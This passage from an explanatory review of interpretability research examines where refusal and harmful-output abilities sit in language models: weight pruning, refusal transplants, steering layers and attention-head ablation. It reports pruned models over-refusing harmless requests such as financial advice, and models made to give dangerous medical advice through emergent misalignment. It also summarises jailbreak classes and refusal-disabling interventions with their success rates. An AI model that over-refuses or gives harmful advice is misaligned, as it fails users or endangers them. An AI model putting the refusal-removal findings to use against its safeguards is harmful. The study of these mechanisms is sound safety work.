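| Supplying the start of the reply | 0.58 → 0.05 | 0.17 → 0.01 | 0.21 → 0.01 |
| The same, with refusal disabled | 0.79 → 0.14 | 0.64 → 0.03 | 0.66 → 0.06 |
| Translation plus a jailbreak instruction | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.15 → 0.00 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
| Many harmful examples in the prompt | 0.43 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.02 | 0.24 → 0.01 |
| Further training on harmless data | 0.30 → 0.04 | 0.20 → 0.08 | 0.22 → 0.15 |

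For the first two rows, the researchers tried many pruning settings and reported the largest reduction among those that lowered accuracy on trivia questions by at most 5 percentage points. In their main experiments, trivia accuracy fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Average accuracy on other standard tests fell from 63% to 58% in Llama and from 66% to 62% in Qwen. These drops are small compared with the drop in harmful output.

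Pruning also made the models refuse more often, so the second row, where refusal was disabled, is the most informative. A lower score there means that the model has become worse at writing the harmful reply. But the requests in that row came from the same collection that the researchers had used to find the weights. On requests from another collection, the same class of attack still scored 0.35 on the pruned Llama, down from 0.67, and 0.13 and 0.46 on the two pruned Qwen models. The pruning settings may also have differed, but two of the three pruned models still showed a good deal of harmful ability under the strongest attack.

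Pruning also didn't protect Llama against prompts filled with harmful examples. With 16 examples, the pruned model scored 0.25 and the original scored 0.22.

Some of the low scores come from incoherent replies. Under the strongest attack, a pruned Qwen model answered one request with a single repeated letter. This resembles pseudo-detoxification, but the incoherence seems to be mostly confined to harmful topics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the coherence of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's harmful replies fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while that of its trivia answers barely changed (0.94 to 0.93).

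The researchers then tested whether each kind of harm has its own weights. They selected weights using one category, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as hate speech, excluding requests that belonged to both. Harmful output fell substantially in every pairing. The weights selected using different harm categories also overlapped much more with each other than with weights selected using trivia questions.

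DINM's edits also transferred between categories, but a general tendency to refuse could explain that. That explanation is less likely here because the method selects weights that support harmful text and never trains the model to apologize. The overlap between the sets is also direct evidence that different kinds of harmful text use some of the same weights.

### Would other weights have done as well?

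Orgad and colleagues ran the kind of random control that DINM's experiments lacked. They removed three random sets of weights, each matched to the pruned weights in number and size within each matrix. Neither harmful output nor general ability changed. This shows that removing just any weights of that size would not have worked, but it is an easy test to pass, because almost no individual weight in a large model matters much.

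A harder test kept the selected weights and pruned the next ones in the ranking. When the attack only supplied the start of the reply, this reduced harmful output nearly as much as pruning the selected weights. When refusal was also disabled, pruning the next-ranked weights was clearly less effective, especially in the Qwen models. The gap was modest in Llama, though pruning the next-ranked weights damaged the model's ability to follow instructions more. The ranking is therefore informative, but there is no sharp line between weights that produce harmful text and weights that don't.

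The third control tested whether the method could separate any ability from the rest of the model. The researchers used it to find the weights responsible for correct answers to 1,000 trivia questions. Removing these weights lowered trivia accuracy and harmful output roughly in proportion in all three models, whereas removing harmful output reduced factual knowledge only slightly.

However, factual knowledge is a very broad ability, and a model probably needs some of it to write useful criminal instructions. Comparing harmful text with a narrower ability, such as writing recipes or legal contracts, would be a better test of whether harmful text is unusual. The researchers acknowledge that the method may be able to isolate other abilities.

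### Over-refusal and recovery

Pruning made the models overcautious about harmless topics close to harmful ones, a change that standard tests of general ability would not detect. Llama refused 2% of requests for ordinary financial advice before pruning and 70% after. The Qwen models usually still answered, but the 14-billion-parameter one now apologized first in 73% of cases, and the larger one in 46%.

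The pruned models also refused more often when asked only to explain why a request was harmful. Llama's refusal rate rose from 50% to 100%, and the smaller Qwen model's rose from 1% to 99%. Both could still give good explanations when the researchers supplied the first few words. But pruning partly impaired Llama's judgment, and it classified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%.

Harmful output partly returned after the researchers trained the pruned models on 30 harmful examples. Another language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 for how useful it would be to a malicious person. Replies from unpruned models with the same training had a median rating of 9. The pruned models' replies were rated lower, and many had the format of a harmful answer without usable details. Pruning therefore made the ability to produce harmful output harder to restore but left the underlying knowledge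 in place.

These results show that the weights are necessary in the limited sense that, without them and without further training, the models are much worse at writing harmful text. The experiments only remove weights, so they do not test whether these weights are sufficient to produce it. Harmful text also needs grammar, factual knowledge and everything else that ordinary text needs, and the method is designed not to prune the weights that ordinary tasks depend on. The pruned weights could be like the fuse in the earlier example of the two lamps.

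### Few weights, many layers

A set of weights is sparse if it contains few weights, and local if those weights are close together, for example in one layer or a few neighboring ones. A set of 40,000 weights spread evenly over 32 layers would be extremely sparse but not local. Each layer would contain 1,250 of them, so no single layer would be the right one to edit. DINM's matrix is local but contains 45 million weights.

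To test whether the harmful-output weights are localized, the researchers pruned only those in a range of consecutive layers and looked for the smallest range that worked about as well as pruning all of them. They decided in advance to call the mechanism localized if that range covered at most a quarter of the layers. They ran the same search for refusal. The table numbers layers from 0.

| Model | Layers | Smallest range for refusal | Smallest range for harmful output |
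|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5 layers (11–15) | 16 layers (2–17) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 6 layers (24–29) | None up to half the model |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 7 layers (40–46) | None up to half the model |

Refusal passed the test easily, but harmful output failed it in all three models. In Llama, the best eight-layer range tested lowered the harm score only from 0.67 to 0.61, while pruning the full set lowered it to 0.35.

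The comparison with refusal is not quite even, because the researchers tested refusal with an older method that removes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own. Five layers therefore contained far more pruned weights, which makes it easier for a short range of layers to have a large effect. The result for harmful output does not depend on this comparison.

In the smaller Qwen model, pruning the selected weights in only the first half of the layers left a score of 0.70, and pruning them in only the second half left 0.63. Pruning them in both halves lowered the score to 0.13. Either half was therefore enough to maintain most of the harmful output, so someone who tested one half at a time would have concluded that neither mattered.

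In Llama, pruning the selected weights in the first 16 layers lowered the score to 0.41, close to the effect of pruning the full set. Pruning those in the last 16 layers left it at 0.67, the same as in the unpruned model. DINM's rule chose layers near the end of LLaMA2-7B, an older model from the same family. If harmful output came mainly from such layers, pruning the second half should have clearly lowered the score. The two models may differ, and late layers may contribute through weights that the model also needs for ordinary text, which this method would have excluded. Even so, this result is some of the most direct evidence against treating the layer of largest difference as the source of harmful text.

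### Separability grows with safety training

There is no obvious reason for a model without safety training to keep harmful text separate from other text. Orgad and colleagues tested this by comparing models at different stages of training. For each model, they measured how far they could reduce harmful output without losing more than a set amount of trivia accuracy. The figures below are for the strongest class of attack, with refusal disabled.

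| Model | At most 5 points lost | At most 10 points lost | At most 20 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12% | 40% | 53% |
| OLMo-3-7B, trained to imitate good replies | 39% | 39% | 55% |
| OLMo-3-7B, then trained on preferences | 83% | 94% | 98% |
| OLMo-3-7B, then trained with reinforcement learning | 73% | 96% | 98% |

Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. Pruning could cut its harmful output by about half, but only with a large loss of general ability.

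The three OLMo rows follow one model through training. After the model learned to imitate good replies, pruning mostly strengthened refusal, and the benefit shrank once the researchers disabled refusal. After preference training, in which a model learns to make the better of two replies more likely, pruning removed nearly all harmful output. The researchers suggest that safety training first adds refusal and later concentrates the generation of harmful text in a smaller, more separate set of weights. They studied only one such sequence and say a more controlled experiment is needed to show whether preference training itself caused the change.

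Results were mixed for base models, which have had no chat training. When the attack supplied only the start of the reply, pruning reduced harmful output by 48% in the base Llama model and 92% in the chat version, while lowering general ability by at most 5 points. In the Qwen models, pruning separated harmful output from general ability about as well in the base versions as in the chat versions. The base Qwen models also refused many requests, so their original training data may have included examples of safe behavior. Among the Qwen chat models, pruning worked best in the two largest and could not separate harmful output from general ability in the one with 1.5 billion weights.

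DINM's best evidence for its choice of layer came from Mistral-7B-v0.1, an early version without safety training. Pruning the base model of version 0.3 reduced harmful output by only 18%, even with a loss of up to 10 points. If version 0.1 is similar, it probably used much the same weights for harmful text as for other text. DINM would then have had no separate "toxic region" to find, and editing the last layer would have worked better for another reason, such as that layer's closeness to the output.

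### Transplanting refusal

Copying weights into a model that lacks a behavior comes closer to testing whether those weights are sufficient to produce it. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this for refusal. In each of two pairs of models with the same architecture, they copied selected weights from the model that had received safety training into the one that had not. They used only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

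Their largest test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts on a pair of 28-layer models. The layers are again numbered from 0.

| Weights copied | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| All weights in the first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| All weights in the second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |
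| MLP weights in layers 20–23 | 11 | 0 |

MLP weights transferred far more refusal than attention weights (61 versus 8), and the smaller tests on both pairs showed the same pattern. Part of the gap may arise because the MLP blocks in these models hold several times as many weights as the attention blocks. But the gap is large, and it is the study's most reliable result.

Zong and colleagues also conclude that refusal is concentrated in layers 8 to 11. They divided the MLP weights into groups of four layers and added one group at a time, always choosing the one that increased refusals most. They chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six combinations of model pair and test set, but in two of the six, this group tied with others on refusals, and they broke the tie by counting other kinds of safe answers. In the second model pair, copying these layers alone produced at most 2 refusals in 30 prompts.

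In the larger test, the difference between 13 and 11 refusals is too small to establish a ranking. The half of the model that contains layers 8 to 11 also transferred fewer refusals than the other half. Layers 8 to 11 may have a special role, but most of the transferred refusal depended on combining them with other layers. Six of the seven groups together produced 64 refusals, but adding the last one reduced this to 61.

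The study provides little evidence about harmful output, because a transplant that restores refusal may not affect the ability to write harmful text. The location it found for refusal also shares only one layer with the pruning result in Llama (layers 11 to 15). Different tests can give different locations if refusal has more than one possible site, and *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models could still refuse without the parts that appeared critical to safety.

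### Seventeen attention heads

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as dangerous medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. Orgad and colleagues reduced this by pruning weights they had identified using the bad examples. Pruning the weights behind harmful replies to harmful requests helped only occasionally, so a shared mechanism for those replies does not seem to account for all harmful output.

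An exploratory experiment posted on an online forum tried to repair a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to give bad medical advice. It ran this model and the original on the same question and copied the outputs of 17 attention heads, all in layers 12 to 19, from the original into the misaligned model. Of 36 medical questions, the misaligned model answered 3 safely, the repaired model 27 and the original 30. A similar repair in a Llama model raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original.

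Making the good model misaligned did not work as well, but that test used a different intervention. It added a single direction to the good model's hidden states instead of copying in the 17 heads from the misaligned model. Safe answers fell from 14 to 9 out of 15, while a random direction of the same size lowered them to 12. This suggests that adding a single direction is not enough to install the behavior, but it doesn't show whether copying the 17 heads would be enough.

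The successful repair doesn't show that the heads produced the bad advice either. The head outputs were copied from a run of the original model, so they also reflected the computation in all its earlier layers. The experiment used one training run per model, a few dozen questions and a language model as the judge, so it is best treated as a suggestion for further work. Most interestingly, the search repaired the Qwen model entirely through attention heads, although it could also choose MLP parts and the harmful training had changed only MLP weights.

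## If the best site changes between inputs, is safety behavior distributed?

In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, DINM's rule usually selected layer 29, but it selected layer 30 or 32 for about 15% of the attacks. Even if the best place to edit really changes from one prompt to the next, that doesn't establish that safety behavior is distributed over the model, in any of the three different senses that claim can have.

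### Three meanings of "distributed"

A behavior may need several parts of the model at once, so that it fails if any one is missing. It may be redundant, so that any one of several parts is enough. Or the model may use different parts for different inputs, for example one group of attention heads to refuse requests about weapons and another to refuse requests for hate speech.

In a simple case, ablation can distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a model refuses 100 harmful requests, and its refusals depend only on parts A and B.

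| How the model uses A and B | Refusals without A | Refusals without B | Refusals without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A for half the requests, B for the other half | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Removing both parts gives the same result in every row, so it shows only that at least one of them matters. A count of 50 is ambiguous too. A and B might each add to a single score, with the model refusing whenever the total is high enough. Removing either part would then make the model stop refusing the most borderline requests, and there could also be 50 of those. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to check which requests the model stops refusing. Removing A and removing B will affect different requests if the model uses different parts for different requests, but mostly the same ones if both parts add to one score.

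Results from real models are less tidy because later parts often compensate for an ablated one, but imperfectly. Ablating a redundant part might leave 97 refusals instead of 100. Choosing which parts to test is also hard. McGrath and colleagues found that a layer's direct contribution to the output predicted the effect of ablating it much less well than one would expect.

### Choosing a layer for each input

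The main evidence that the best site changes between inputs comes from steering experiments. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat (32 layers) and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat (40 layers), using 13 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about personality, moral views and attitudes relevant to AI risk.

At each layer, they computed the average difference between hidden states for the desired and the undesired answers, and added it at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then measured how strongly the model preferred the desired answer $y_+$ to the other answer $y_-$:

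$$m = \log p(y_+) - \log p(y_-)$$

Their score, called steerability, is the slope of the line that relates $m$ to the strength. If raising the strength by 1 raises $m$ by 1.3, the steerability is 1.3.

For each set of questions, the fixed layer was the one with the highest average steerability. The best layer for an individual question was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. Steering at each question's best layer instead of the fixed one increased steerability by an average of 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

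These gains are inflated because the layer for each question is chosen after seeing the results. The fixed layer is one of the candidates, so the best result for a question can't be lower than the fixed layer's result. Suppose eight layers work equally well, with an average steerability of 1.0, but quirks of wording typically shift each result up or down by 0.3. The highest of the eight would average about 1.43. Choosing a layer for each question would then seem to raise steerability by 43%, even though no layer is better than the others.

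The distances can also arise by chance. If the best layer fell at random among the 15 layers centered on the fixed one, it would be 3.7 layers away on average, almost exactly the figure for Llama.

To choose layers without hindsight, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the text of a question. They tested it on the half of the questions they had not used for training or tuning.

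| Model | Steerability at the fixed layer | Steerability at the predicted layer | Gain | Gain in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.26 | 1.50 | 19% | 55% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 1.49 | 1.68 | 12% | 86% |

The predictor achieved about a third of the hindsight gain in Llama and a seventh in Qwen. The rest of the gain may be chance, or real variation that the predictor missed. But the gains on new questions were consistent across five runs, so the best layer depends to some extent on the question.

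Some of this dependence may come from the steering vector, since each layer used one average vector for all questions. With these average vectors, predicting the layer raised steerability from 0.23 to 0.99 in Qwen3-32B, a newer model. When Gadgil and colleagues also predicted a separate vector for each question, steerability was 0.87 at a fixed layer and 0.98 with a predicted layer. A layer can therefore look wrong for a question just because its average vector works poorly for that question. In the two older models, however, predicting the layer still brought gains of 13% and 10% with separate vectors.

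Most questions also seem to have several good layers. On average, steering at a question's second- or third-best layer still beat steering at the fixed layer, but steering at its fourth-best did not. If layers had differed only by chance, the fourth-best of 32 or 40 would easily have beaten the fixed layer, so the choice of layer matters somewhat.

None of these questions is a request for harmful text. Gadgil and colleagues also ran a smaller test with questions from a safety dataset. They scored it by the probabilities of a given safe response and a given unsafe one, and did not judge whether the model's own replies were safe. In Llama, steering at a fixed layer had almost no average effect (−0.05), while predicting the layer raised steerability to 0.86. Even with the predicted layer, steering shifted the model toward the safe response on only 56% of the questions, compared with 48% at the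 fixed layer.

### How much does the expected answer explain?

When a model can answer only "Yes" or "No", the best layer to steer might depend only on which answer the steering should produce. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, tested this on statements about six traits. A model shows one of these traits, the desire to find allies, by answering "Yes" to "I work best with others who share my goal" or "No" to "I hate helping others".

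They steered two 32-layer models, three layers at a time. They tried all 4,960 possible sets of three layers on every test statement to find the best set in hindsight. They also trained a small network to rank the layers for each new statement.

Their control was much simpler. It had two fixed sets of three layers, one for statements where "Yes" shows the trait and one for statements where "No" does, and a classifier predicted which set to use. The table gives the average increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that shows the trait. The averages come from the reported results for the six traits and exclude statements on which the model was already almost certain of that answer.

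| How the three layers were chosen | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One set for all statements | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Two sets, one for each predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| A set predicted for each statement | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| The best set for each statement in hindsight | 32.5 | 21.7 |

In Llama, the control with two sets worked about as well as the network that predicts a set for each statement, and in Aya it worked clearly better. Predicting the answer alone closed two thirds of the gap between a single set and the best choice in hindsight in Llama, and more than four fifths of it in Aya. The comparison somewhat favors the control, because finding its two sets took 155 times as many trial runs as training the network. With equal numbers of runs, the control still did better in all 12 comparisons in Aya but did worse in 8 of 12 in Llama.

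The correct answer may matter so much because steering at some layers pushes a model toward the word "Yes" or "No" regardless of the statement. Nelwan and Wicaksono steered Llama at the layers with the largest average effects. In the cases where this lowered the probability of a correct "No", it raised the probability of a correct "Yes" by about 10 to 19 points. Such an effect comes from the answer format, so it is weak evidence of where a model represents a trait. It is even weaker evidence of where a model produces harmful text, which has no fixed answer words.

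To see whether the best layers depended on anything about a statement besides its right answer, they steered each statement at the best layers for a different statement with the same right answer. For a trait about wanting to have an impact on the world, Llama gained 33 points with a statement's own layers, 30 with layers from a statement with the same answer, and 13 with layers from a statement with the opposite answer. In all 12 combinations of trait and model, a statement's own layers did better than layers from a statement with the same answer, by between 1.8 and 9.8 points.

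Nelwan and Wicaksono interpret this as real structure specific to each input. But each statement's own layers were chosen as the best of 4,960 sets for that statement, so no other set could have done better on it. Only the size of the gap is informative, and choosing the layers after seeing the results inflates it.

Many of the sets were also nearly interchangeable. The steering vectors for layers 13 to 19 pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya. The three layers with the largest individual effects often differed from the set found by exhaustive search, but their average gain over all test statements was at most about 2.6 points smaller. In Aya, 61% of the best sets included one of the first three layers, which had hardly any effect. Counting the layers in the best sets would therefore exaggerate how widely a behavior is spread.

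### Four explanations for a site that moves

The best site may change between inputs because of noise, when several layers work almost equally well. In the 64-layer model that Xu and colleagues studied, patching worked about equally well at every layer from 51 to 60. A search for the single best layer could return any of these for a given prompt, even if the model computed its refusals the same way each time.

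Redundancy could have the same effect. If several parts can each produce a behavior, small differences between prompts may determine which part is best to change.

The model may instead have separate mechanisms for different topics. If refusals of weapons requests depend on layer 10 and refusals of hate speech requests depend on layer 20, the best site will change with the topic, and an edit that works for one topic may have no effect on the other.

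Finally, different prompts may trigger the same mechanism at different layers. A model might recognize a blunt request for bomb instructions by layer 8, but recognize the same request inside a story only at layer 16. If the same later parts of the model then turn this recognition into a refusal, the best site changes between the two prompts even though there is only one refusal mechanism.

Gadgil and colleagues built a tiny model in which the best layer to steer differs between inputs, even though all inputs pass through the same matrices. A score measures how well the output matches the desired behavior. For one input, steering at layer 1 raised the score from 1 to 3, while steering at layer 2 lowered it to 0. For another, steering at layer 1 lowered the score from 1 to 0, while steering at layer 2 raised it to 6. The results differ largely because a step between the two layers sets negative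 numbers to zero, which erases part of one input's hidden state and leaves the other input's hidden state unchanged.

The next table lists what we would expect to observe under each explanation.

| Explanation | After rewording the prompt | Best and second-best layers | Changing other prompts at this prompt's best site | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in a flat curve | The best site jumps around | Almost tied | Works about as well | One part may still be essential for every prompt |
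| Redundancy | It may jump between a few sites | Close | Works fairly well | Removing one part does little, removing all of them does a lot |
| Separate mechanisms | It stays the same | Clearly different | Works only for similar prompts | Each part matters only for its own kind of prompt |
| One mechanism at different depths | It stays the same unless the request becomes easier or harder to recognize | Clearly different | Works less well, but improves at each prompt's own depth | Removing the shared later parts affects every prompt |

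None of these tests is enough by itself. Rewording an input can show that its best site is stable, but a stable site is consistent with both separate mechanisms and a single mechanism that acts at different depths. Steering experiments give similar results for noise and redundancy, and only ablation clearly distinguishes them.

The rewording test could also correct for choosing the best layer in hindsight. Researchers could write ten versions of each request, choose the best layer using five of them, and measure the gain on the other five. If layer 12 scores 0.61 and layer 17 scores 0.60 on the first five, but the order reverses on the others, the choice between them is noise. If layer 12 scores 0.9 and layer 17 scores 0.4 on both halves, the preference for layer 12 is real.

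Gadgil and colleagues ran a fairly similar test. They added a sentence telling the model that it did or did not have the trait, without retraining the predictor. With average steering vectors, the predicted layers still beat the fixed layer by 12% to 47%, which is good evidence that the variation in the best layer isn't pure noise. But the questions didn't change, so the test doesn't show whether the best layer would stay the same if they were reworded.

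Nelwan and Wicaksono found that when they repeated the same computation, rounding changed the best single layer for 3.0% of the statements. The effect of steering hardly changed in those cases, so the layers were almost tied. Rewording a statement disturbs a model far more than rounding does, so it would probably change the best layer for more statements.

### What DINM's choices can show

DINM's choices are weak evidence that safety behavior is distributed. It selected only from the last four layers in LLaMA2-7B-Chat and always selected the same layer in Mistral. Neighboring late layers share most of their running sum, so layers 29 and 30 may have nearly the same divergence score, and a small difference in wording could determine which is higher. The score also doesn't measure the effect of an edit, so the highest-scoring layer can change even if the best place to edit stays the same.

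To test whether the variation matters, researchers could edit layer 29 for the 182 attacks where the rule chose layer 30, and layer 30 for the attacks where it chose layer 29. If the swapped edits worked as well, the choice between the two layers would be unimportant. If they worked much worse for both groups of attacks, different attacks would seem to need different sites.

The layers DINM chooses are also weak evidence that harmful behavior comes from one part of the model. Differences between hidden states tend to accumulate with depth, so even if nine categories of harm came from nine different parts, each could produce its largest difference in a late layer.

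Edits transfer between categories, which seems to be stronger evidence against separate mechanisms, because editing one should not affect the others. But a general tendency to refuse could also explain the transfer.

In LLaMA, the transfer was also incomplete. About 98% to 100% of replies were safe when an attack came from the edited category, compared with 73% to 83% for the other categories. The gap could mean that different kinds of harm partly depend on different parts of the model, or that the edit picked up the vocabulary of its own category. Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with both explanations.

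The pruning experiments gave better evidence of shared weights, but those weights were spread over many layers. A mechanism can therefore serve many kinds of input without being in one place.

### Attention heads in several layers

Ablation is the clearest way to distinguish redundancy from noise, and one experiment on refusal comes close to the test needed. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) intervened on attention heads in Phi-4-mini, one at a time or in groups, and checked whether the model still refused harmful requests. Two people labeled 198 responses, 33 for each condition, without knowing which intervention had produced each response. They agreed on 194, and a third person decided the other four.

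| Heads affected | Requests refused | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 | – | – |
| One head | 32 of 33 | −3 | −15 to +8 |
| Five heads in one layer | 30 of 33 | −9 | −24 to +3 |
| Seven heads in another layer | 30 of 33 | −9 | −24 to +3 |
| Ten heads in several layers | 8 of 33 | −76 | −87 to −56 |
| An older group of 26 heads in several layers | 14 of 33 | −58 | −73 to −38 |

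The two groups that spanned several layers had effects far too large to be due to chance. Fifteen prompts had labeled responses from both the unmodified model and the model with the ten-head intervention. The model went from refusing to not refusing on 11 of these prompts, and never the reverse.

Frank selected the 198 responses from 720 after labeling began, because the first annotator had completed fewer than half of them. This unplanned selection probably did not bias the comparison, because it did not depend on the labels or text of the responses.

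The results for the single head and the groups within one layer are inconclusive, so these heads may still have an effect. The interval for each within-layer group includes a drop of up to 24 points. If one of these groups lowered refusals from 100% to 90%, we would expect about 30 refusals out of 33, which is the number observed. With so few responses, an ordinary significance test would detect a drop of that size only about one time in ten.

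The comparison also doesn't show that spanning several layers made the difference. The groups contained different numbers of heads, and the ten-head group may have included more influential ones. A fairer test would compare single-layer and multi-layer groups of the same size whose heads have similar individual effects. It would also include random groups.

If refusal needed all of these heads together, intervening on one should have stopped it, but the model still refused 32 of 33 requests. The results fit redundancy better, but they would also fit if each head added a little to a total that is normally well above what a refusal requires. Counting refusals can't distinguish these cases, but measuring the probability of a refusal after intervening on each additional head could. The probability would fall gradually if the heads' contributions add up, and stay nearly constant at first if the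 heads are full substitutes for each other.

The heads also don't all act independently. In three models, Frank found an attention head in a middle layer whose removal reduced the contributions of 10 of the 14 later heads tested. In Qwen3-8B, this head ranked 292nd of 1,152 by its direct contribution to the output, so a search for the largest contributions would have missed it. Some of the later heads may therefore strengthen a signal they receive, which doesn't mean they could produce a refusal without it.

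It is unclear how far the result for Phi-4-mini applies to other models. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the corresponding head also weakened two of the three later heads tested. But when Frank intervened on groups of heads in several layers at once, 29 of 30 responses were still refusals by an automatic count, compared with 30 of 30 before the intervention. Gemma may have other parts that can produce a refusal, or the groups may have left out the heads that matter most.
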